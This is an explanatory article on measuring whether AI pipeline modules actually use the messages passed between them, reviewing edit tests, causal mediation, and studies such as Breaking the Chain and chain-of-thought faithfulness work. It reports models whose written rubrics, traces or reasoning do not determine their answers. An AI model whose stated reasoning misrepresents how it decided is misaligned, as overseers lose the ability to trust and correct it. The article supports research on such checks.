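# Testing modular AI pipelines by editing the messages between modules

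## Pipelines that pass text, and what an edit test measures

A modular AI pipeline is a system made of separate parts, each of which passes its output to the next. A simple example uses two models to answer questions about photographs. The first, a captioner, takes a photo and writes a description, such as "a red mug on a wooden desk, next to a laptop". The second, a language model, takes that description and a question ("What colour is the mug?") and writes an answer. The description is the message, the captioner is the sender, and the language model is the receiver. In other pipelines the message is a plan, a filled-in grading rubric or the text that a search tool returns. Sometimes one model is both sender and receiver, as when it writes a checklist and then uses it to make a decision.

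Engineers like such messages partly because people can read them. If the answer is wrong, a developer can check the caption to work out whether the captioner got the colour wrong or the language model mishandled a good description. People can also correct the messages. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a doctor who corrects an item on a diagnostic checklist and a teacher who adjusts a rubric score, each expecting the final decision to change accordingly.

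Both uses assume that the message contained the information that determined the outcome, which a clear caption doesn't establish. If the language model also receives the photo, it may take the mug's colour from the pixels. The caption and answer will then agree because both derive from the same photo, but correcting the caption wouldn't change the answer. Even without the photo, the language model may answer from general knowledge, as it could if asked the colour of a banana. In either case, the logs would look the same as if the answer had depended on the caption.

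Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found an extreme case in which messages were informative but almost entirely unused. They trained pairs of small neural-network agents to play games in which each agent sends a symbol, picks an action and collects a reward from a payoff table that changes every round. The symbols came to predict their senders' next actions. But when the researchers substituted other symbols and recomputed the receiving agent's choice, the substitution made practically no difference in 89.3% of games with two actions per player and 99.9% of games with eight. The symbols stayed just as informative when the researchers scrambled them in transit throughout training, so their usefulness to the receiver can't explain the correlation. It arose because symbols and actions shared network layers, and it nearly vanished when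 the researchers used separate networks. A later survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), draws the general lesson that an informative message doesn't guarantee communication, since the receiver could be ignoring it. These were toy agents, so the result doesn't show how often language models disregard their messages.

### Faithfulness, and the two questions inside it

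The property a reader wants from a message is usually called faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations coincide with correct answers, even though the highlighting is unrelated to how the model decided.

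Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a faithfulness test should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because those judgements measure plausibility. They also argue that calling a system "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verifying, and a pipeline with readable messages is especially likely to be described that way. They want faithfulness measured by degree, because a determined critic can find a counterexample to nearly any method, which is a good reason to report rates over many cases instead of a verdict.

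For a pipeline, the word covers two easily confused questions: whether a module does its stated job, and whether the next module uses its output.

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) studied whether each module does its stated job in neural module networks, which turn a sentence into a small program whose steps are trained neural modules. For example, "All the dogs are black" becomes a program that finds the dogs and counts them, picks out the black ones and counts those, then compares the two counts. They call a network module-wise faithful if each module outputs what its name describes. To measure this, they collected human annotations of the correct intermediate outputs for 536 examples from NLVR2 (deciding whether a sentence is true of a pair of photos) and 215 from DROP (questions about a text passage that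 need counting, sorting or arithmetic).

On NLVR2, the network with the most flexible counting module reached 71.2% accuracy with a faithfulness score of 0.11, while the most faithful variant reached 68.7% accuracy with a score of 0.47. The score is an F1, which combines precision and recall. Perfect outputs would score 1, but the object detector limited the achievable score to 0.89. In the dogs example, a basic network gave the right verdict even though its "find" module had missed one of the dogs, because the network had merged finding and filtering into a single step. On DROP, faithfulness is measured by cross-entropy, so lower is better. Training the modules on their intermediate outputs lowered it from 11.2 to 6.5 and improved the answers very slightly.

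The score was low because the flexible counting module received visual features of the image as well as the output of the modules before it. It could learn to do their work itself, so training did little to make "find" locate things. Replacing it with a module that simply adds up the probabilities it receives raised faithfulness to 0.28 but lowered accuracy by about three points. Text inputs can cause the same problem. Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, describes how a module meant to locate things "left of the cube" may pick up the word "red" from the question and start filtering by colour as well. Restricting or supervising modules can help, but Berlot-Attwell notes that restricted modules can learn less and supervised ones need extra annotation.

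Comparing outputs with human annotations conflicts slightly with Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep human-provided labels out of faithfulness tests. It seems reasonable here, because the claim under test is that "find dogs" finds dogs, and people know where the dogs are. But the comparison doesn't show whether later modules use the output. A captioner could describe every mug correctly while the language model ignores the caption. Or the captioner could get a mug's colour wrong and the language model could repeat the error, in which case the caption would be wrong about the photo but would still show where the answer came from. Edit tests check whether the message is used, and they require only the answer that the edited message implies, which need not be the correct one.

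### The causal graph

Let $X$ be the input (the photo), $M$ the message (the caption) and $Y$ the answer. One arrow runs from $X$ to $M$, because the captioner works from the photo, and another runs from $M$ to $Y$, because the language model works from the caption. If the language model also receives the photo, a third arrow, the direct route, runs from $X$ to $Y$. A bypass happens when the input affects the answer only through the direct route and the message, though present, has no effect.

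We can't distinguish these arrows using logs alone, because the photo affects both the caption and the answer, but we can with an intervention. The notation $do(M=m^*)$ means setting the message to $m^*$, whatever the sender wrote, and leaving everything else unchanged. An interface edit is this kind of intervention, made after the sender has finished and before the receiver starts.

Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is "blue" and 0 otherwise. Let $x$ be a photo of a red mug and $x'$ the same photo with the mug recoloured blue. $Y_x$ is the answer when the whole pipeline runs on $x$, $M_x$ is the caption that the captioner writes for $x$, and $Y_{x,m}$ is the answer when the language model gets photo $x$ with caption $m$. $E$ is an average over many photos. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines three quantities, which in this notation are as follows.

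The total effect:

$$TE = E[Y_{x'}] - E[Y_x]$$

Recolour the mug, run everything again, and see how much more often the answer is "blue".

The natural direct effect:

$$NDE = E[Y_{x',\,M_x}] - E[Y_x]$$

Give the language model the recoloured photo but keep the old caption. Any change must have come by the direct route.

The natural indirect effect:

$$NIE = E[Y_{x,\,M_{x'}}] - E[Y_x]$$

To measure the indirect effect, we keep the photo of the red mug but supply the caption that the captioner would have written for the blue one. Any change in the language model's output must have come through the message. If the language model never receives the photo, the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect equals the total effect.

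An edit test estimates $E[Y_{x,m^*}] - E[Y_x]$, which is very close to the indirect effect. The two are equal when the edited caption $m^*$ is what the captioner would have written for a blue mug (edits that no sender would write are a separate problem).

Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but may not in others. Suppose a language model answers "blue" only if the photo and caption both show blue. Changing only the photo or only the caption from red to blue has no effect, but changing both always changes the answer to "blue", so the direct, indirect and total effects are 0, 0 and 1. If blue in either source is enough, all three effects are 1. In the first model, editing a red mug's caption to "blue" would not reveal that the model uses the caption, while editing a blue mug's caption to "red" would remove the answer "blue" every time.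 It is therefore worth running edits in both directions when a direct route is open.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to language models, with single neurons and attention heads as $M$ and gender bias as the outcome. Medical researchers can rarely measure natural effects directly, because the same patient can't both take a drug and not take it. Vig and colleagues pointed out that software doesn't have this problem, because one can run the same input under any intervention.

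When a pipeline is rerun after an edit, the random draws may differ from those in the original run, and language models usually sample their output. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) calculates the resulting error for a four-step chain with a known structure. A retrieval step draws 0 or 1 at random. A later tool call copies that value nine times in ten and inverts it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two values. The other two steps have no connection to the outcome, and one of them comes before the retrieval. Redrawing that first step and rerunning everything after it with fresh randomness also redraws the retrieval value, so the first step gets exactly the same measured effect as the retrieval.

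Reusing the original random draws fixes this, and both useless steps now score exactly zero. But the retrieval also scores zero on about one run in ten. This happens when the tool call inverts the value, so changing the retrieval shifts the two halves of the average in opposite directions and the shifts cancel. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence than one that changes as predicted.

### Running the test

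The procedure has six steps.

1. Record a run. Save the input, the message, the answer and the receiver's settings, including whatever controls its randomness.
2. Edit the message. Change one detail that bears on the answer, so that "red mug" becomes "blue mug".
3. Write down the predicted effect, meaning the answer that the edited message implies. Doing this before the rerun stops anyone from fitting the prediction to the result. (In some tasks a fixed rule computes it.)
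4. Rerun the receiver on the edited message, with the same photo, question, prompt and settings. The sender doesn't run again.
5. Run control edits, which should change nothing: a paraphrase of the caption, say, or a swap of the laptop for a lamp. An unedited rerun is a useful addition.
6. Score the results. The follow rate is the share of edited cases in which the answer becomes the predicted one. The flip rate is the share in which the answer changes at all. The control rate is the share of control edits that change the answer.

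Rerunning a pipeline without an edit shows how much its answers change on their own. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, used a similar control on a pair of agents, one drafting an answer and the other reviewing it with evidence of its own. They compared runs with and without the draft, using the same number of model calls in each. On a benchmark of database queries, the reviewer (GPT-4o mini) switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 17 times with the draft and twice without it, so considering the question a second time accounts for little of the change.

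An easier approach is to compare accuracy with and without the message, but this can miss the effect entirely. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested agents that pass internal vectors instead of text, replacing the message at the boundary and holding the rest of the receiver's computation fixed. On grade-school maths problems, adding the message lowered one small model's accuracy by only 1.00 percentage point, because two larger effects nearly cancelled. A message taken from a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the content belonging to the right problem recovered 5.17 of those points.

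### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the pipeline first answers "red" for 200 photos of red mugs. A tester then changes "red mug" to "blue mug" in every caption and reruns the pipeline. Now 120 answers are "blue", 60 are still "red" and 20 are something else, perhaps "green" or "there is no mug". Paraphrasing the same 200 captions while keeping the mug red changes 10 answers.

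- Follow rate: 120 / 200 = 60%
- Flip rate: (120 + 20) / 200 = 70%
- Control rate: 10 / 200 = 5%

Since none of the original answers was "blue", the follow rate is also the estimate of the indirect effect.

The flip rate overstates use of the message because it counts the 20 stray answers, which changed to something the caption didn't imply, perhaps because the edit produced an odd sentence or the model was already close to undecided. Subtracting the control rate gives 65%, which is still too high because a changed colour can disturb the receiver more than a paraphrase does. In a second invented pipeline, the same edit changes 140 answers to green, yellow or refusals, and none to "blue". The flip rate is again 70%, but the follow rate is zero, so correcting the captions would not steer the pipeline's answers.

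The 60 answers that stayed "red" are harder to interpret. If the language model also receives the photo, bypass is the likely explanation. If it doesn't, the edit may have been incomplete because some other phrase in the caption still implies red. Gong and colleagues saw something similar. When they reversed both a draft's conclusion and the reasoning behind it, accuracy moved in the expected direction in all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark. When they changed only the answer line and one sentence stating the conclusion, the effect reached statistical significance in 4 of 9.

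Earlier work on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, also counted any change in the answer as evidence that the model used the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the forerunner of today's edit tests, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) truncated that reasoning, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier questions.

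Later metrics often use the same scoring. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) includes a test that replaces all of the reasoning with three dots and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes at all. *Project Ariadne* (2026), which audits agents, scores faithfulness as one minus the similarity between the old and new answers, so an irrelevant new answer can score very well. Both metrics would give the scattering pipeline a high score.

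*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) goes part of the way towards a fix. Its index is the effect of intervening on the reasoning minus the effect of a control intervention, divided by the sum of the two (with safeguards for tiny values). Bypass is 1 minus this index. The paper measures effects differently, but putting the mug pipeline's flip and control rates into the formula gives (0.70 − 0.05) / (0.70 + 0.05), or about 0.87, and so a bypass of 0.13. Yet 30% of the answers didn't change, and only 60% changed to the answer the caption indicated. Subtracting the control's effect corrects for background noise but doesn't show whether the answers changed to match the caption.

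Gong and colleagues checked the direction of change in 82 cases where the reviewing agent gave up a correct answer after receiving the draft. In 77 of them (94%), the new answer was the specific wrong answer in that draft. Random disruption would be very unlikely to produce that. This check is weaker on yes-or-no questions, because any flip lands on the predicted answer, so the follow rate equals the flip rate. For those questions, the control edits are the main protection against mistaking noise for use of the message.

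## Editing rubrics, fact-check answers, queries and code traces

Changing "red mug" to "blue mug" in a caption has an easily predicted effect, but if a tester rewrites one sentence of a long argument, two people may disagree about what the conclusion should now be. When they disagree, nobody can tell whether the receiver followed the edit. Somov and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule, written as a function $C$, maps each message $m$ to the decision it implies, $C(m)$. Every edit then has exactly one right outcome, and a short program can compute it before the rerun.

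The rule is simplest in RiceChem, a collection of student answers to college chemistry questions. The model reads a question and a student's answer, marks each rubric item True or False, and gives a grade, which the prompt defines as the number of True items.

In one example, a student had to explain why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. The rubric has eight items, such as whether the student "correctly cites decreased electron electron repulsion". Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, marked seven of them True and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed the item about how potential energy relates to ionization energy from True to False, kept the question and the student's answer the same, and asked for the grade again. That left six True items, so $C$ gives 6, and the model also gave 6.

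The same model is both sender and receiver here. The researchers insert the edited rubric as the start of the model's own reply and stop at "Final grade (0-8):", so the model only has to add a number. It can still see the student's answer, so it could grade that directly without relying on the rubric.

### Four tasks and two kinds of edit

| Benchmark | Task | Message | Edit | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
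| RiceChem | Grade a chemistry answer | Rubric of 6–8 True/False items | Flip rubric items | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | Judge a claim Supported or Refuted | Yes/no answers to 1–7 questions about it | Flip answers | 178 |
| TabFact | Judge a statement about a table | Formal query over the table | Swap columns or operators | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | Predict what a Python function returns | Trace of variable values, 3–15 steps | Change a value | 788 |

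The paper's example for CRUXEval is a function that adds 1 to its input, stores the result as `y`, and returns `y` times 2. Called with 3, it returns 8, and a correct trace shows `y = 4`. The researchers change this to `y = 7`, so the predicted effect is an output of 14.

The rule can be applied without the original input in only two of the four tasks. In RiceChem, the receiver needs only the rubric. In AVeriTeC, it needs only the yes/no answers, but the prompt printed in the paper doesn't include instructions for combining them into a verdict, so the model has to infer this from the worked examples. In TabFact and CRUXEval, the receiver also needs the original input to apply the rule. A query has to run on the table, and `y = 7` leads to 14 only because the last line of the function doubles `y`. A tester therefore couldn't block the direct route in these two tasks by hiding the input.

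The researchers make two kinds of edit. When the model's message is right, they make a counterfactual edit by introducing an error that should change the decision, as in the silicon example. When the message is wrong, they correct it by replacing it with the benchmark's reference version (the "gold" message). A correction is closer to what a teacher or doctor would do.

The paper illustrates a correction with another student's answer to the silicon question. Qwen-3 8B gave the answer a grade of 6. When the researchers replaced the model's rubric with the gold rubric, which has two True items, the model correctly changed the grade to 2. The paper describes the original rubric as supporting a 6, but that rubric has only four True items, so the model's grade was inconsistent with its own rubric before the edit.

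### Scoring

The first score measures how often the model's decision agrees with its own unedited message. Let $\hat m_i$ be the message the model writes for item $i$, $\hat y_i$ its decision, and $N$ the number of items.

$$F_{ID} = \frac{\text{number of items with } \hat y_i = C(\hat m_i)}{N}$$

ID stands for "in-distribution", meaning the model wrote the message itself. $F_{ID}$ can be high even if the model bypasses the rubric, since the rubric and the grade may agree only because both come from the student's answer.

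The second score also requires the decision to agree with the edited message $m_i^*$, where $\hat y_i^*$ is the decision after the rerun.

$$F_{Strong} = \frac{\text{number of items with } \hat y_i = C(\hat m_i) \text{ and } \hat y_i^* = C(m_i^*)}{N}$$

The gap, $\Delta = F_{ID} - F_{Strong}$, is the share of items on which the decision matched the original message but not the edited one. The paper also reports $F_{OOD}$, which checks only the second condition and is therefore the follow rate. (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", and whether edited messages look unnatural to the receiver is a problem of its own.)

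$F_{Strong}$ counts the corrected silicon grade as a failure because the model's original grade didn't match its original rubric, even though the model followed the correction exactly. The follow rate is therefore useful alongside $F_{Strong}$.

### How often decisions followed the edits

Somov and colleagues tested twelve models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, ranging from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They turned off random sampling, which removes one source of noise. Averaging the paper's scores over the twelve models gives:

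| Benchmark | $F_{ID}$ | Follow rate | $F_{Strong}$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The paper reports a gap of around 18 to 23 points on the three benchmarks other than TabFact. TabFact's small gap is only weakly reassuring, because the gap can't be larger than $F_{ID}$, which was only 0.29. Dividing $F_{Strong}$ by $F_{ID}$ gives the share of initially consistent items that stayed consistent after the edit, which is 75% for TabFact, 72% for RiceChem, 65% for AVeriTeC and 49% for CRUXEval. By that measure, TabFact looks similar to RiceChem, and code traces have the least control over the answer.

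Some of the low scores probably have nothing to do with faithfulness. TabFact answers are True or False, so guessing would agree with a working query about half the time. The average was only 0.29, so many of the models' queries probably didn't run, or the scoring program couldn't read the answers. Llama-3.2 3B scored 0.00 on every TabFact measure, which is hard to explain otherwise. The researchers extracted messages and answers by simple pattern matching, so a model that departs from the requested format gets the same score as one that ignores the edit.

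Larger models generally followed rubrics better. Within the Qwen family, the follow rate on RiceChem rose from 0.26 for the 1.7B model to 0.86 for the 32B model, and was 0.83 for the 235B model. This pattern would be expected if small models mainly struggle to count True items reliably. Skipping the rubric offered little benefit, since the models graded correctly 27% of the time without one and 28% of the time when they filled it in.

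The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did worst on code. Its answer matched its own trace on 74% of CRUXEval items, but matched the trace both before and after the edit on only 16%. It predicted the functions' real outputs correctly 71% of the time, the highest accuracy of the twelve models. It could evidently work out most answers from the source code, and it seems to have kept doing so after the trace changed.

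The paper calls the pattern on code "inverse scaling", but this description fits Qwen only loosely and Llama not at all. From the smallest model to the largest, the Qwen follow rates were 0.26, 0.22, 0.35, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.17. The rates for the three Llama models rose with size, from 0.24 to 0.29 to 0.47. Skill at code doesn't fully explain the difference either. Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen-3 14B had similar accuracy on CRUXEval (0.48 and 0.51), yet Llama followed edits 47% of the time and Qwen 27%. How a model was trained probably matters as much as its size.

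Work on free-form reasoning has found both patterns before. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Anthropic's announcement of the chain-of-thought tests by Lanham and colleagues, reported that larger models tend to rely on their written reasoning less often than smaller ones. *Bypassing the Rationale* found almost total bypass of the written reasoning on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On grade-school maths, the reasoning had more influence on problems that needed several steps of arithmetic. It seems that a written message tends to matter when the model can't easily get the answer without it.

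### Corrections and counterfactual edits

Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact, also present on CRUXEval, and smallest on AVeriTeC. Somov and colleagues conclude that editing messages changes a right answer more reliably than it repairs a wrong one. That would be a problem for the teacher and the doctor, who mostly want to repair wrong answers.

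The direction of the difference is surprising because two features of the test favour corrections. First, a receiver that ignores the rubric and works out the true grade from the student's answer is credited with following a correction, but fails on a counterfactual edit. Second, a correction may leave the decision unchanged, for example when two marking errors cancel, so the model can pass by repeating its original grade.

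However, the two kinds of edit apply to different items. Corrections go to items on which the model got the message wrong, and these are likely to be harder, with longer functions, vaguer student answers or more complicated tables. A model that couldn't trace a function may also struggle to compute its last step from a correct trace. To control for difficulty, one could take the items a model got wrong and compare its follow rate when given the gold message with its follow rate when an error is introduced into that message. Without that control, the asymmetry shows that corrections fail more often in practice, but not that models treat a correction differently from any other edit.

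### Handing the rule to a tool

A model might fail to follow an edit because it relies on the original input, or because it tries to apply $C$ and makes a mistake. To tell these causes apart, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that computes $C$. The model copies its rubric into a tool call as a list of True and False values, and the tool returns the grade. On TabFact the model passes the query, and on CRUXEval it passes the trace. The researchers then edited the message as before and checked whether the tool's result matched the edited message.

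The gap fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and benchmark. The clearest exceptions were small models on RiceChem, where the gap was still 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B. The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent starting points. Its discussion of the tool lists gaps of 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.62 for Qwen-3 1.7B before the change, but its main results list 0.41 and 0.17.

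Somov and colleagues take the drop to confirm that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty computing $C$. But on CRUXEval they take a similar drop as evidence of active bypass, because having to pass the trace to a tool stops a model from working out the answer from the source code. The experiment can't support either reading by itself, because with the tool the model neither applies the rule nor chooses the decision. It only has to copy a message that appears just above the tool call, which both a model that would have ignored the rubric and a model that would have miscounted it can do.

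Among the paper's other results, accuracy on unedited items is the most useful for separating the explanations. If the tool had only saved the models some arithmetic, accuracy should have stayed the same or risen. On average it fell from 0.59 to 0.50 on AVeriTeC, from 0.49 to 0.28 on TabFact and from 0.40 to 0.30 on CRUXEval, and barely changed on RiceChem, from 0.28 to 0.29. A decision computed strictly from the message will repeat any mistake in it, so the models had probably been reaching some right answers despite messages that implied wrong ones. Malformed tool calls must account for part of the fall (Llama-3.2 3B went from 0.52 to 0.09 on AVeriTeC), but probably not all of it.

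Accuracy without any message also suggests bypass. On AVeriTeC, the models averaged 0.82 when they judged claims directly and 0.59 when they filled in the answers first, so they could do the task without the message and did it better that way. The paper has no such baseline for CRUXEval, where it would have been especially informative. The best evidence for bypass there is that Qwen3-235B had the highest accuracy of the twelve models and the lowest follow rate. Difficulty is a poor explanation for its failures to follow, because doubling 7 is no harder than doubling 4.

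These results suggest mostly computational difficulty for small models on RiceChem and mostly bypass for large Qwen models on CRUXEval. On AVeriTeC, they suggest a good deal of bypass, perhaps mixed with uncertainty about the unstated rule. TabFact is harder to interpret because some of its queries may not have run.

Two further measurements would give a more direct answer. One is to count how often a model that misses the target repeats its original decision. A grade that stays at 7 after an edit implying 6 suggests bypass, whereas a grade of 5 suggests miscounting. The published scores record only whether the answer hit the target. The other is what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect, which means fixing the message at a chosen value and changing the input:

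$$CDE_m = E[Y_{x',m}] - E[Y_{x,m}]$$

Here a tester would keep the rubric unchanged, swap in a different student's answer, and check whether the grade changes. The grade should move in a consistent direction if the model is grading the answer directly, but not if it is merely bad at counting.

Whatever the explanation, the tool is a good choice for a real pipeline. If the grade is supposed to be the number of True items, ordinary code can count them, so a teacher who changes an item is certain to change the grade. But this guarantee covers only the last step, and using the tool lowers accuracy when the messages are worse than the model's direct judgement. The tool also can't be used when nobody can write down the rule, as with most medical decisions.

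### Stronger prompts

In the standard setup, the model isn't told that someone may have edited its message. It receives a student's answer followed by what looks like its own rubric, and the two conflict. A real teacher's correction could be labeled as one, so Somov and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. In the first, they warned the model that an outside intervention may have altered the message and told it to give the message priority over the original input. In the second, they went further, calling the message "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and telling the model that compliance with it is all that counts.

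The paper describes the improvement as limited and inconsistent, which is fair for the two models its main text discusses. For Qwen-3 8B, the strongest prompt raised $F_{Strong}$ on RiceChem from 0.52 to 0.63, left it at 0.30 on CRUXEval, and lowered it on AVeriTeC from 0.31 to 0.21. For Llama-3.1 8B, $F_{Strong}$ fell on RiceChem and rose on AVeriTeC.

The full results show larger gains for some bigger models. On AVeriTeC, $F_{Strong}$ rose from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B, from 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen-3 14B, and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B. On RiceChem it rose from 0.70 to 0.86 for Qwen3-235B. These gains also bear on the dispute over difficulty and bypass, because neither addition explains how to get from yes/no answers to a verdict. An instruction that raises Qwen-3 32B's follow rate from 0.60 to 0.84 has therefore probably changed which evidence the model relies on.

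The prompts lowered average accuracy on unedited AVeriTeC items from 0.59 with the standard prompt to 0.54 and then 0.51. Qwen-3 8B dropped from 0.63 to 0.39, and even Qwen-3 32B, which followed edits much better, dropped from 0.72 to 0.58. Qwen3-235B went from 0.40 to 0.00. On a choice between two verdicts, zero accuracy almost certainly means that the scoring program couldn't parse the answers, so including that model overstates the average loss. But nine of the other eleven models also lost accuracy or stayed within a point or two of their starting accuracy, and the large drops can't be dismissed as formatting errors without checking the outputs.

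 Leaving out Qwen3-235B, the average still falls from 0.61 to 0.56.

### Training models to follow edits

Somov and colleagues also fine-tuned two 8B models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Each prompt $x$ contained an edited message. The preferred response, $y_w$, gave the decision that the edited message implies, and the rejected one, $y_l$, stubbornly kept the original decision. For any response $y$, let

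$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before training. This measures how much more likely the training has made that response. The training minimises

$$L = -E\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(y_w) - r(y_l))\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the trained model comes to favour the edit-following response more strongly than the original model did. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, regulates how far the model moves from its starting point.

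For Qwen-3 8B, the results were:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | $F_{ID}$ | $F_{Strong}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.63 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 |
| TabFact | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 |

On RiceChem, the score for following edits rose from 0.52 to 0.73, which the paper presents as a substantial gain. $F_{ID}$ rose slightly more, so the gap between the two widened from 0.11 to 0.13. Among items where the grade matched the original rubric, the share that also matched the edited one went from 83% to 85%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the model getting better at turning any rubric into a grade, which is useful but isn't what the training pairs were meant to teach.

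On AVeriTeC, the training had almost the opposite of its intended effect. The model became more consistent with its own answers, but $F_{Strong}$ fell from 0.31 to 0.29 and the gap grew from 0.41 to 0.64. Accuracy on unedited claims rose by 29 points, which is odd for training on edited messages. Somov and colleagues don't describe a separate test set, so the model may have learned the particular claims, of which there are only 178. The code results are more encouraging, since $F_{Strong}$ rose by more than $F_{ID}$ for both models, although the scores for Llama-3.1 8B varied a lot between training runs.

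### The front-door criterion

Somov and colleagues present their protocol as an application of Pearl's front-door criterion. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, devised it for cases where researchers can observe a system but not experiment on it. In the paper's illustration, smoking causes tar deposits in the lungs, and tar causes cancer. An unobserved gene may cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine, so comparing smokers with non-smokers could mislead. The criterion shows how to recover the effect of smoking from data on all three observed variables. With smoking as $X$, tar as $M$ and cancer as $Y$, the formula is

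$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', m)\,P(x')$$

Front-door adjustment works only if every causal path from $X$ to $Y$ runs through $M$, no unblocked common cause links $X$ and $M$, and $X$ blocks any confounding between $M$ and $Y$. The first condition rules out a direct route from $X$ to $Y$. But in the rubric test, the model reads the student's answer along with the rubric, and the researchers wanted to find out whether it uses that answer directly. Assuming the front-door structure would mean assuming that it doesn't.

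The experiment doesn't need the criterion, because the researchers set the message themselves and rerun the model. They observe $Y_{x,m^*}$ directly instead of inferring it from passive data. The follow rates are valid whether or not a direct route exists. The causal framework that fits the test is in Pearl's paper on direct and indirect effects, which Somov and colleagues also cite. It allows for both routes.

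### How far the results reach

The protocol needs gold messages to decide whether a model's message is right and to supply corrections. Few real tasks come with gold messages, and fewer still have an exact rule for getting from the message to the decision. The researchers also report no control edits. This omission matters most on AVeriTeC and TabFact, where only two verdicts are possible.

All twelve models have openly available weights, and none is close to the current frontier. The researchers turned off the Qwen 3 models' built-in reasoning mode, which generates a long chain of reasoning before the answer. With that mode on, a model might check the edited rubric against the student's answer, detect the conflict and report it.

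In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested twelve open models that reason before answering. They placed a flawed argument at the start of each model's reasoning and let it continue. A model could depart from the argument without losing its coherence score if it identified the flaw, so the faithfulness score doesn't measure how often models followed the argument and isn't comparable with the figures above. Code generation scored lowest of the seven tasks, at 24%, followed by maths at 28%, while legal questions scored 70%. Qwen3-32B scored much higher than Qwen3-8B overall (73% against 42%), but only slightly higher on code generation (25% against 21%). Switching reasoning off therefore isn't the only reason that written steps have weak control over answers about code.

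Testing closed models this way is harder because their providers often prevent users from editing the reasoning. When Han and colleagues instead supplied the altered reasoning in a separate conversation turn, the models frequently treated it as something the user had written.

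## When the edited message is unlike what the sender would write

Suppose the language model sees both the photo of the red mug and the caption, and a tester changes the caption to "a blue mug on a wooden desk". The captioner would almost never write that about this photo. If the language model still answers "red", it may ignore captions in general, or it may normally use them but have disregarded this one because it conflicted with the photo. If the answer changes, the conflict itself may have caused the change. The caption and photo usually agree in ordinary runs, and the model may use captions quite differently then.

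Whether an edit is off-distribution depends on the input as well as the wording. "A blue mug on a wooden desk" is a normal caption, but not for this photo. A receiver can detect the mismatch only if it can also see the photo. The rubric tests were open to this problem because the model could still read the student's answer. Some of what looked like bypass in those tests may have been a sensible response to an implausible rubric.

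### Lessons from deleting pixels and words

The same problem came up earlier in research on image classifiers. Many methods estimate which pixels a classifier relied on, and a common way to check an estimate is to blank out those pixels and see how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected to this check in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A classifier trained only on whole photos may do badly on a photo with blank patches even if the missing pixels held nothing useful, so a fall in accuracy could come from lost information or from the strangeness of the image.

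Hooker et al. measured how much unfamiliar inputs affect a classifier by blanking out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained from scratch on photos with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53%, recovering about 63 of the 76 points lost. The remaining pixels evidently still held most of the information needed to classify the photos. Their remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), is to retrain after every removal and use the retrained model's accuracy to judge the estimate of which pixels matter.

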